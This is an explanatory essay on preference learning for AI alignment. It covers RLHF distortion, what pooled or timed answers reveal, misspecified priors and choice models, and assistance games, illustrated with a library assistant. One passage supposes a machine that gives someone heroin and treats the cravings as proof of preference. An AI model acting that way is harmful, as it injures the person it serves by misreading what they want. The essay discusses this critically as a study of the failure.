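Ranking two options wrongly matters little if they are almost equally good. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) therefore measure how much utility a method can lose, which they call its *distortion*. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the method's choice, in the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 can end up with half the achievable utility. They assume unlimited comparisons, utilities between 0 and 1, and people who all follow the Boltzmann model with the same *β*.

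Their main result is that if each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*D* = (*β*/2) · (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*))

when there are many options. Suppose people choose their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time. Then *β* is about 4.6 and *D* is 2.34.

The proof builds a population whose answers carry no information. Suppose 2.3% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.7% value it at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With *β* = 4.6, the few strong preferences cancel out the many very slight ones, and every comparison splits evenly. The special option has an average utility of 0.023, against 0.0098 for each other option. Any method can only guess which option is special, and with many options the guess will almost always be wrong.

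Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a single utility function and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate utility function but has the same distortion. *Nash learning from human feedback* instead looks for a way of responding, possibly a random mixture, that people would prefer to any alternative at least half the time. Its responses therefore at least tie with those that maximise average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that two options can tie in people's choices only if their average utilities differ by a factor of at most *D*.

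| Method | Free to choose any response | Kept close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about *β* and *β*²/4 when *β* is large; at most 5.5 at *β* = 4.6 | Grows at least exponentially with *β* |
| Nash learning | *D*, or 2.34 at *β* = 4.6 | At most *D* |
| Any method, with one answer per person | At least *D* | At least *D* |

The last column matters because developers usually penalise a model for drifting far from its starting version. In the library example, suppose 96% of members value a concert at 1, a talk at 0.22 and a film at 0, while 4% value the film at 1 and the others at 0. Most of the old forms compared the concert with either the talk or the film. With *β* = 4.6, the talk beat the concert 4.6% of the time and the film beat it 4.9% of the time, so the fitted function ranks the film above the talk. This ranking does no harm while the library can hold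 concerts. If concerts become impossible, the library will choose the film, with an average utility of 0.04, over the talk, with 0.21. Members asked to compare the talk and the film would have picked the talk 70% of the time, but hardly any of the forms made that comparison.

These are worst cases and do not show how much a typical system loses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when people compare responses from the starting model itself. Oko and colleagues call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the title of a 2026 follow-up, so how well it performs is not settled. The figures also depend on the shared *β* and the common scale from 0 to 1, without which average utility would not be defined.

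The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to votes from many users. In the worst case, the top-ranked model could be much worse for users on average than a lower-ranked one.

### What anonymous answers cannot reveal

Changing the method cannot recover information that the answers do not contain. Suppose the assistant knows that *β* is 1 but is unsure which of two towns it serves. The first has the usual 60% Qs and 40% Cs. In the second, 35.5% of members value the quiet evening at 2 and 64.5% value the concert at 1, with the other event worth 0 to each. Members of both towns choose the quiet evening 48.6% of the time. But the concert is better on average in the first town, by 0.8 to 0.6, while the quiet evening is better in the second, by 0.71 to 0.64. If each member fills in one anonymous form, even a million forms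 will not change the assistant's probabilities for the two towns.

Halpern and colleagues explain that examples like this exist whenever the chance of choosing an option does not rise linearly with the utility gap. If it did, we could calculate the average gap from the overall share of choices. The Boltzmann model is nonlinear, so the same share can come from many different mixtures of strong and weak preferences.

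Even when everyone answers without error, pooled answers can fail to reveal how preferences are distributed across the population. Suppose half of the members rank a quiet evening first, a talk second and a concert third, while the other half rank them in the opposite order. Every comparison between two options splits evenly. The same happens if half rank the talk first, the quiet evening second and the concert third, and the rest reverse that order. The talk is nobody's favourite in the first case and half the members' favourite in the second. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that pooled comparisons still put an upper limit on the share of people who like each option best. People who like the talk best choose it in every comparison that includes it, so their share cannot exceed the talk's lowest share of wins against any other option.

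Rules other than the average need even more information. Two of the rules considered earlier, maximising the Nash product and helping the worst-off type, depend on whether a crowd is indifferent or evenly divided, and one anonymous answer per person cannot show which.

### Asking each person more than once

If the library links each member's answers, it can learn more than the overall share. A member asked the same question twice gives the same answer 68.0% of the time in the first town and 67.2% of the time in the second. The assistant can now tell the towns apart in principle, but the difference is so small that it would need pairs of answers from more than ten thousand members to be reasonably sure which town it was in.

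Repeating the question to each member reduces the uncertainty but never removes it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) proves that for any fixed number of repeats per person, two populations can produce identical patterns of answers and still differ in which option is better on average. If *p* is a member's chance of choosing the quiet evening, then *d* answers from each member reveal only the population averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *pᵈ*. A member's utility gap is log(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*β*, and no finite list of those averages determines the mean gap across members.

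Asking about different options can work better than repeating one question. Halpern and colleagues review studies in which two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of types, so a developer could apply any rule for combining the types. Those studies assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as how loud an event is and how late it ends, so answers about one pair of events give information about other pairs. They also assume some further conditions on the population. If the features leave out something that members care about, the guarantee no longer applies.

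The members who answer must also differ enough from each other. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies systems that learn a shared set of features and each user's own weights on them. Kang proves that they learn efficiently only if users' weights vary in every direction that could change someone's best response. If nobody in the survey cares how late an event ends, the system may never learn to represent that feature properly.

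For some decisions, the assistant only needs to know whether disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Saravanan and colleagues show how to measure this by subtracting how often one member disagrees with herself from how often two different members disagree, then doubling the result. With *β* = 1, two random members of the library disagree 50% of the time, and one member asked twice changes her answer 32% of the time, so lasting differences account for about 36% of the variance in the answers. The anonymous forms alone were consistent with any figure from 0 to almost 100%.

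Besides independent answers, their method requires that each member's type stays the same between the two questions and that people with no preference tick a box at random when the form forces a choice. If those people tend to tick the first box, their indifference can't be told apart from support for whatever is listed first. A "no preference" box avoids this.

The amount of data needed may be an obstacle. Suppose the library wants to be 95% sure of handling one question correctly when the case is not too close to call (at least 0.1 from each cut-off). The guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 single answers and 1,000 answers with the extra box. Such guarantees are cautious, and 64 or fewer repeats per question worked well in the researchers' simulations, where the cases were clearer.

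### Timing the answers

Asking people repeatedly requires keeping track of who they are. But *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover the average utility gap from one anonymous answer per person, if the developer also records how long each person took. The method uses the evidence-accumulation model described earlier, with *b* as the threshold at which a person decides. Without the response times, the model reduces to the Boltzmann model with *β* = 2*b*.

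The earlier formula, which divides the average choice by the average response time, is right for one person answering many times but wrong for a crowd, because people with weak preferences take longer and so count for more. In the library, with *β* = 1, it would put the concert ahead by 0.06 instead of 0.2.

Echenique and colleagues therefore convert each answer separately. They derive a function of the response time that, multiplied by the choice, equals the person's true gap on average, however large that gap is. Each estimate is very noisy, but the noise cancels out over a large crowd and leaves the average gap. They also show how to estimate *b* from the pattern of very fast responses. With enough data, distortion falls to 1, the best possible value.

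In simulations, the standard method's error stopped shrinking as data accumulated, while the proposed method's error kept falling. The researchers also used records of 98 people choosing between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and checked how closely each method could match the direction of that average from anonymous answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the standard method levelled off at about 0.993, and the proposed method reached 0.998 with 5,000 answers. The improvement was small because pooling had introduced little error in this dataset.

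The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which is equivalent to giving everyone the same *β*. Response times can therefore show that the Cs feel twice as strongly as the Qs only if both groups are equally cautious. It also needs data that developers do not normally keep, since the standard preference datasets for language models contain no response times.

### Assuming symmetry, or changing the question

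The *sign estimator* of Aouad and colleagues needs no new data, but it assumes that people's deviations from the average are symmetric. For everyone who likes an option more than average by some amount, someone else must like it less by the same amount. Under this assumption, the majority in every comparison prefers the option with the higher average utility. This is because when two options have equal averages, the people who favour one exactly balance those who favour the other, and the vote splits evenly. Raising one option's utility for everybody then gives it a majority.

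The method therefore fits a utility function that agrees with as many answers as possible, without accounting for the size of each majority. Standard fitting is designed to match the size of every majority, which gives wrong results even in symmetric populations. In the case that Aouad and colleagues analyse most fully, where the differences between options follow a bell curve, standard fitting weights each person by the variance of her choices, so people with firm preferences count for less than they should.

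They tested the method on simulated people modelled on real ones, without making the population symmetric. The estimated direction of average preferences was 41 degrees from the true one, compared with 63 for standard fitting, and the share of comparisons ranked wrongly fell from 12% to 8%. These results may not hold for real people. The library example also shows how the assumption can fail. The sixty Qs' utility for the concert is 0.8 below the average, while the forty Cs' is 1.2 above it. If everyone answers without error, the sign estimator chooses the quiet evening, as the standard method does.

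A form can also ask people to pick the best of three options. Halpern and colleagues report that, under further assumptions about how people choose, the answers can identify almost everything about how utilities vary across a population. A simpler approach is to ask for ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting utilities to numerical ratings by least squares gives the average utility of every option, whatever the hidden context. In the library, the anonymous ratings would average 0.6 for the quiet evening and 0.8 for the concert. The proof requires members to report their utilities on a common scale, so a C's 2 must represent twice as much utility as a Q's 1.

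## What goes wrong when the machine's prior or its model of choice is wrong?

In the library examples, the assistant has mostly had the right list of types and the right model of how members choose. A real assistant could start with the wrong share for each type, have no type that matches a member, or be wrong about how her choices depend on what she wants. More data about a member usually corrects a wrong starting share. But if her type is missing, more data can make the assistant confident of something false, and some mistakes about how people choose can't be detected from their choices.

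### A prior from the wrong sample

Suppose the library estimates its prior from weekday-morning visitors, 95% of whom are Qs, although only 60% of all members are. Ben, a C, has just joined. He has to pick the concert three times before the assistant rates him as more likely to be a C than a Q, just as in the earlier example of a town where 95% of members really were Qs. The assistant's caution was right in that town, but here 40% of members are Cs like Ben.

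The assistant should book Ben a concert once the probability that he is a C passes one-third. With the correct prior of 0.40, it would do so from the start, but with the wrong prior, it waits until he has picked the concert twice. About 22% of Cs will mistakenly choose a quiet evening at least once in their first two choices and wait longer, since one quiet choice cancels roughly one and a half concert choices. The Qs gain from the error, because the assistant gives them quiet evenings from the first week.

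Only Ben's own choices can correct the assistant's mistaken 95% figure. Surveying more weekday-morning visitors would make the assistant more confident in it. In a shared hall, the assistant also uses this figure as a weight, so it scores the quiet evening at 0.95 and the concert at 0.10. The correct scores are 0.6 for the quiet evening and 0.8 for the concert.

Correcting a wrong prior depends on the machine applying Bayes' rule, since the network in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* can stay wrong about a person indefinitely. Even with Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise the probability of a type if the prior sets it to exactly zero.

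### When the right type is missing

Cleo does not care which event the library holds. Over twenty weeks she has picked each one ten times. An assistant that started from an even prior now gives a probability of 0.998 that she is a Q.

Type Q predicts a quiet choice 73% of the time and type C predicts one 12% of the time. Cleo makes a quiet choice 50% of the time, which fits neither type but is closer to Q. One quiet choice and one concert choice together have a probability of 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197 if she is a Q and 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.105 if she is a C, so each such pair multiplies the odds of Q by 1.87. Ten pairs multiply them by about 530. Bayes' rule compares the types only with each other, so it doesn't account for how badly both predict Cleo's choices.

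The general result uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, this time to measure how badly a candidate *q* predicts data that really follow a distribution *p*:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · log(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)).

For Cleo, the divergence is 0.12 for type Q and 0.43 for type C, so the log of the odds in favour of Q grows by about 0.31 per choice, without limit. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior of a wrong model ends up confined to a set of candidates that depends on the model, the prior and the real source of the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for much richer models that the posterior concentrates around the candidates with the smallest divergence.

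Berk also found that the posterior may never settle if several candidates remain. In the library, the two types fit equally well if somebody picks the quiet evening 39.5% of the time. As her choices came in, the assistant would swing forever between near-certainty that she is a Q and near-certainty that she is a C.

Cleo loses nothing by this, since she is happy with either event. But Dan slightly prefers concerts, by 0.2, so he picks them 55% of the time and makes the quiet choice the other 45%. That is above the 39.5% line, so the assistant becomes certain that he is a Q and every week gives him the event he likes less.

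Misreading people like Cleo can also distort a decision for everyone else. Suppose the membership is 45 Qs, 30 Cs and 25 people who don't care. The concert should win by 60 to 45. If the assistant counts the indifferent members as Qs, the quiet evening wins by 70 to 60.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this problem with a robot arm that people correct by pushing it while it works. If someone pushes the arm for a reason that none of the robot's candidate objectives covers, the robot still revises its objective, in a way the person did not intend. Keeping a distribution over objectives does not prevent this, because the method assumes that one of the candidates is right. Bobu and colleagues noticed that such a push is not the best way to achieve any of the candidate objectives. Their robot estimates how relevant each correction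 is to its candidates and learns cautiously from those that seem irrelevant. In a study with people correcting a real arm, this reduced the unintended learning.

### Options the person never had

The assistant can also have the right types but be wrong about what a member could have chosen. If the concert sold out before Ben reached the desk, his choice of the quiet option carries no information about him. If the assistant's model includes both options, it will still raise its probability that he is a Q from 0.5 to 0.86.

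*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The researchers used simulations to measure the effect of these errors. A simulated person crosses a grid with patches of lava, choosing the best route from a limited set. The robot sees the route and computes a posterior over how much the person minds lava and each extra step. It then plans its own route using the posterior mean. Regret is the true reward the robot loses compared with a robot that knows the person's real options, so regret can be negative if the mistake happens to help. For each kind of error, the researchers ran 24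 cases across four grids.

| Options the robot assumed | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some invented | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some invented | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. The regrets in the first two rows cancel exactly, as Freedman and colleagues prove they must. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain.

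The mean in the last row doesn't show that a few cases went very badly, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In one example, the person had only two routes, both long and through lava, and took the slightly better one. The robot didn't know about the worse route and wrongly believed that shorter routes with less lava were available. To the robot, the person seemed to have picked the worst route, so it inferred that they preferred lava and longer routes, when the opposite was true.

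In a fifth grid, the researchers gave the simulated person the plausible human habit of considering only routes that ended at the square called the goal. The best route avoided the lava and never reached that square. This small mismatch produced a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, since the worst errors happen only when the robot is unaware of an option the person rejected. This is sensible protection against disasters, but assuming too many options can also cause errors, as it does in the peanut example.

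### When two sources disagree

Contradictory conclusions about a person's preferences can reveal that a model is misspecified. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A system that learns from her words will be confident that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her actions will be confident that she prefers cake, so at least one of them has a wrong model. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness.

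Bayes' rule would multiply the two likelihoods, which can give strange results. Suppose the library has a third type, who wants talks. Ada's questionnaire has a likelihood of 0.95 under type Q, 0.04 under the talk type and 0.001 under type C. Her bookings have the same likelihoods with Q and C swapped. The products are 0.00095 for both Q and C, and 0.0016 for the talk type. With an even prior, the talk type is the most probable, at 46%, although neither source gave it much support.

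Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the machine to fall back on a broad distribution over reward functions instead. Their method simulates the behaviour that each of the two original reward functions would produce, mixes the two sets of behaviour in a random proportion, and infers one reward function that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with other proportions produces the distribution. They prove that acting on any reward function in the distribution gives a true return no lower than acting on the worse of the two original reward functions.

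One test of the method used a small simulated kitchen and a planner that avoids closing off options. Flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. When one source favoured cake and the other toast, the agent should make dough and then stop until it learns more. It usually did this, but sometimes it did nothing. The method also did not allow for the possibility that both sources were partly wrong and Alice wanted pasta. A variant that recombines the two sources feature by feature does allow for this, so it keeps the flour, but it then fails to make the dough needed for both cake and toast. There is a trade-off between acting on what the sources agree on and guarding against both being wrong.

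Spreading the probability over other types makes sense when both sources describe one person. If the questionnaire came from Ada and the bookings from Ben, both could be accurate, and spreading the probability would only obscure a real disagreement between them.

### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough for a machine to learn both how people choose and what they want. They use *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her biases. The machine observes *π*, what she does in every possible situation, and looks for a planner *p* and a reward function *R* such that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

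Suppose Ben always goes to the concert. At least three pairs fit perfectly:

- Ben likes concerts and picks what he likes.
- Ben hates concerts and always picks what he likes least.
- Ben has no preferences and goes to concerts regardless.

Every reward function fits Ben's behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward function and produces *π* anyway. Watching Ben in more situations does not help, because the problem remains even if the machine knows what he would do in all of them. Asking him does not help either, because his answer is more behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function it cannot rule out is at least half of the largest loss possible.

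Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The paper's main claim is that this preference does not help here. It measures the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and the argument has four steps:

1. Applying *p* to *R* gives *π*, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than *π* itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are barely more complex than *π*. For example, a program can give a reward of 1 to whatever Ben does and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. On this account Ben never makes a mistake.
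3. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more characters. A Ben who hates concerts and chooses badly is therefore about as simple as a Ben who likes them and chooses well.
4. An account that people would find reasonable needs information that *π* does not contain. Irrelevant numbers can change what shoppers will pay, for instance, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account has to specify how much of each price is bias, and people from different cultures, or even one person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as irrational.

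The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth rests on plausibility, and Armstrong and Mindermann label it a conjecture. The third alone causes trouble for a machine that uses probabilities as weights. If a reward function and its negative have equal probability, they cancel in the weighted sum, every event gets the same score, and the machine has no reason to prefer one event to another.

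Further data cannot settle which account of Ben is right. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this kind of problem to having two scientific theories that predict exactly the same observations. The theories' relative probability never changes, but this hardly matters because either one can be used to make predictions. In Ben's case it matters a great deal, because one account of him calls for more concerts and the other for none.

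People judge each other's wants and weaknesses, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not learn from observation alone, and hope that a machine could start from a few of these and learn the rest from data. This hope looks well founded in the library, where assuming that members pick the event they prefer more often than not is enough to rule out that Ben hates concerts. That assumption is not enough to determine whether Alice's cake is a preference or a lapse, and people who share most of their normative assumptions may still disagree about her.

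Examining how a person reaches a decision may help. In the paper's example, a poker player with a strong hand stays in against an opponent who is betting confidently. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which suggest that she will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he will win. These opposite motives lead to the same move, but the steps of her reasoning would differ.

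The post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* concludes that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because nearly all of the difficulty lies in the rule that links preferences to behaviour. A machine that assumes people choose what they want, apart from random slips, could give someone heroin and treat the requests for more as proof of a preference that is easy to satisfy. A commenter replied that a machine which treats the person's preferences as fixed but unknown cannot expect to gain by steering its own evidence, so it would have no incentive to create the craving. But the commenter accepted that such a machine might offer heroin as a test, see the person ask for more, and draw the same wrong conclusion. It would still be wrongly assuming that the requests show what the person wants.

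### How much error can the inference tolerate?

No choice model will be exactly right, so it matters in practice whether a nearly right model gives nearly right preferences. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) identified which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. They count a learned reward function as good enough if it ranks all courses of action in the same order as the true one. By that standard, a wrong choice model is harmless only if, whatever people's true reward function is, they behave as the model predicts for some reward function that gives the same ranking.

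A wrong value of *β* passes this test because it rescales the inferred rewards without changing their ranking. This is reassuring if the machine serves one person, but not if it adds up several people's reward functions, because the scale of each function then determines that person's influence.

Other errors distort the ranking itself. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that even mild mistakes about how steeply a person discounts the future, or about where actions lead, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a member is indifferent between a film today, worth 1 to her, and a concert in 60 days. If the assistant assumes that she discounts by 1% a day, it infers that the concert is worth 1.8, but if she really discounts by 3% a day, the concert is worth 6.2.

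They also warn that, even if the choice model is right, a reward function can be adequate where the machine learned it and fail elsewhere. Several reward functions may explain the same behaviour in one environment but lead to different behaviour in another.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same two researchers, measures the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the true and inferred reward functions rank everything the same way. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Part of this sensitivity comes from the scale, which ignores how strongly a person feels. If a member picks the quiet evening 50.1% of the time and a quirk of the booking form lowers that to 49.9%, the inferred preference reverses and the error is 1, although she hardly cares which event she gets. The case of the film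 and the concert is more worrying, because there a small mistake leads to a large misjudgement of something the member does care about.

These results show what can happen, and typical errors may be smaller. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors, which shrank as the models improved. This gives some reason to keep refining choice models even if they will never be perfect.

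### What the remedies cost

Researchers have refined choice models by adding known human habits, such as discounting the near future more steeply than the distant future. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from someone who is still learning, without the usual assumption that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. Each refinement can remove one error, but only if someone already knows about the habit.

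Designers can also add more types. If the assistant's list includes an indifferent type, with a prior of one-third for each type, Cleo's twenty choices give the indifferent type a probability of 0.92. But the assistant then learns more slowly about everyone else. One quiet choice from Ada now raises the probability that she is a Q to only 0.54, compared with 0.86 when there were two types. Adding more planners is riskier than adding more preferences. A type who wants concerts but picks against his own wishes could make the same choices as a Q, and the assistant could never tell them apart.

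Nobody can list every type, so the assistant might include a "none of these" hypothesis. Bayes' rule can use this hypothesis only if it assigns probabilities to a member's choices. Suppose it treats the member's rate of quiet choices as unknown, with every rate equally likely, and the assistant gives the hypothesis a starting probability of 10%. Cleo's twenty choices raise that probability to 40%, and forty evenly split choices would raise it to 84%. But "none of these" has no utility function, so it contributes nothing to a weighted sum. If the assistant leaves it out, the members whose choices the model explains worst will get the least weight. To avoid that, somebody has to choose a default utility function for them, or the library has to ask them what they want.

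Checking whether a model fits the data requires no extra hypothesis. A true Q would pick the quiet evening ten times or fewer out of twenty only 2.3% of the time, so Cleo's record should make a librarian suspicious. But the same check would raise about 23 false alarms among a thousand true Qs. It also catches only models that predict badly, so no such check would catch the account of Ben as a man who hates concerts and always chooses wrongly, which predicts his behaviour perfectly.

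Another approach is to update more slowly. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, study the rule

new belief = (1 − *γ*) × old belief + *γ* × Bayesian update,

where *γ* shrinks as evidence accumulates, for example as 1/*n* after *n* observations. They prove that the belief settles on whichever mixture of candidates predicts the data best, whereas Bayes' rule settles on the best single candidate. For Cleo, the mixture is 62% Q and 38% C, which correctly predicts that half of her choices will be quiet. For Dan it is 54% Q, and the assistant rightly gives him concerts. If one of the candidates is true, the slow rule still finds it. A belief that stays mixed is therefore a sign that the model is wrong, provided the candidates make different predictions.

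The slow rule can also do worse than Bayes' rule. In one example from Bervoets and colleagues, the model exaggerates how strong the evidence is. Bayes' rule ends up putting all the probability on the true state, while the slow rule stops at 71%. In another example, the model misreads the evidence, and Bayes' rule ends up putting all the probability on the wrong state, while the slow rule keeps 29% on the right one. A more common remedy among statisticians is to raise each likelihood to a power below 1, but this only delays the point at which a single candidate has all the probability.

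If the library doubts its prior, it can keep a set of priors and act only when they all lead to the same choice. Suppose it thinks that between 5% and 40% of members could be Cs. For a new member, the two ends of this range lead to different bookings. After the member chooses one concert, the probability that they are a C lies between 0.15 and 0.69, and the bookings still differ. After two, it lies between 0.36 and 0.88, and every prior in the set leads to booking the concert. The drawback is that until then the assistant must either ask or fall back on some other rule. A set of priors also gives no protection against a missing type. After Cleo's twenty choices, every prior in the set gives a probability above 99.8% that she is a Q.

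## What goes wrong when the person and the machine start from different priors?

So far the library's members have picked events without considering what the assistant would learn from their choices. Someone who knows that a machine is learning from her may choose differently to show it what she wants. How much she needs to show depends on the machine's prior. If she is wrong about that prior, the machine can serve her badly even when the prior is accurate and its list of types is complete.

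### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the usual model of this situation, which is also called an *assistance game*. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. That function is drawn at the start from a probability distribution that both players know, called the common prior. The machine pursues the person's reward without copying her tastes, so if she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her and not for itself. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people, who may have reasons to mislead the machine.

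Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if she were alone, which is often not her best choice in an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of someone who values each paperclip at *θ* and each staple at 1 − *θ*. The machine initially treats every *θ* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She makes two items while it watches, and then it makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

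Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. She would make two staples if she were acting for herself, because they are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if the machine sees two staples and assumes she is acting for herself, it learns only that *θ* is below 0.5. It then plans for the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the machine makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

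Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − *θ*) to her, and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51. These values are equal when *θ* is 41/92, or about 0.45. She should therefore make one of each whenever *θ* is between 0.45 and 0.55. A machine that knows this should no longer take one of each to mean that she is exactly indifferent, and if she makes two staples, it should infer an average *θ* of 0.22 instead of 0.25.

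Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, using 500 random reward functions. A demonstrator acting for herself went straight to the best spot and stayed there. A demonstrator who was teaching the robot also visited the second-best area, and the robot did better afterwards on every measure. The robot learned most when it modeled her as choosing well but not perfectly.

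The common prior matters because of another of their results, that there is always a best pair of strategies in which both players need to consider only the current situation and the machine's posterior. To follow such a strategy, the person has to keep track of the posterior, so she has to know the machine's prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes that both players know the prior, which lets either of them calculate the machine's posterior after each action.

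A real person would struggle to meet this assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their solution in effect programs both players in advance, which nobody can do to a human. The assumption also becomes less realistic as the games grow. Earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses about 10⁴⁰⁰. No user could know the probability of each of those goals.

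### Stopping too early

Ben, the new member who likes concerts, assumes that the assistant started with even odds of his being a Q or a C. He picks the concert once, then stops because he thinks the assistant now gives a 77% probability that he is a C, well above the one-third it needs to book a concert. But the assistant started at 95% Q, as in the earlier example, so it now gives only a 15% probability that he is a C and books him a quiet evening. A second concert choice would have raised that probability above one-third, and the assistant would have booked him a concert.

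The result can be worse if the assistant also treats Ben's stopping as evidence. Suppose nine in ten members choose again when they think the assistant is about to book the wrong event, and only one in ten does when they think it has the right one. If the designers assumed that members know about the 95% prior, the assistant will expect a C to choose again after one concert choice. It will expect a Q who picked the concert by mistake to stop, because it was going to book a quiet evening anyway. When Ben stops, the assistant therefore lowers its probability that he is a C from 0.15 to 0.02.

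Collecting more data about the members would not help, because the mistake is about the assistant. Showing Ben the planned booking before it becomes final would probably help, and repeated play may help too. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who learn over many rounds, in a game that is defined without a prior and allows the person's preferences to change.

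### Should a machine assume that people are teaching it?

Milli and Dragan compare two kinds of person and two kinds of robot in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019). A *literal* person simply pursues her objective, and a literal robot assumes she does. A *pedagogic* person chooses what would best inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes she is doing this.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees her take the pavement. A robot that assumes she is literal lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one-third. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic lowers it to zero, which is right if she was teaching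 but a serious mistake if she happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both players receive the same payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot.

The proof has three steps. A pedagogic person does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. A pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A designer who doesn't know which kind of person the robot will meet therefore gets a better worst case from the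 literal robot.

They then used data from an earlier experiment in which sixty people, recruited online, moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a second person would learn from their route and that they would also earn that person's points. Those teaching a learner were more likely to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles.

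As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic robot watching literal people inferred the reward function less accurately than a literal robot watching people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot had done better with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly.

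One explanation is that not everyone who is asked to teach does so. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people acting for themselves better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. In another simulation, each person mixed the two styles from step to step. The pedagogic robot scored 97% when everyone used the same mixture, but 90% when the mixture varied between people as it did in the data.

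At 90% it would still have beaten the literal robot, so the participants must have differed from the model in other ways too. For example, people in the model teach a learner who initially considers all eight reward functions equally likely, and the participants may have imagined a different learner.

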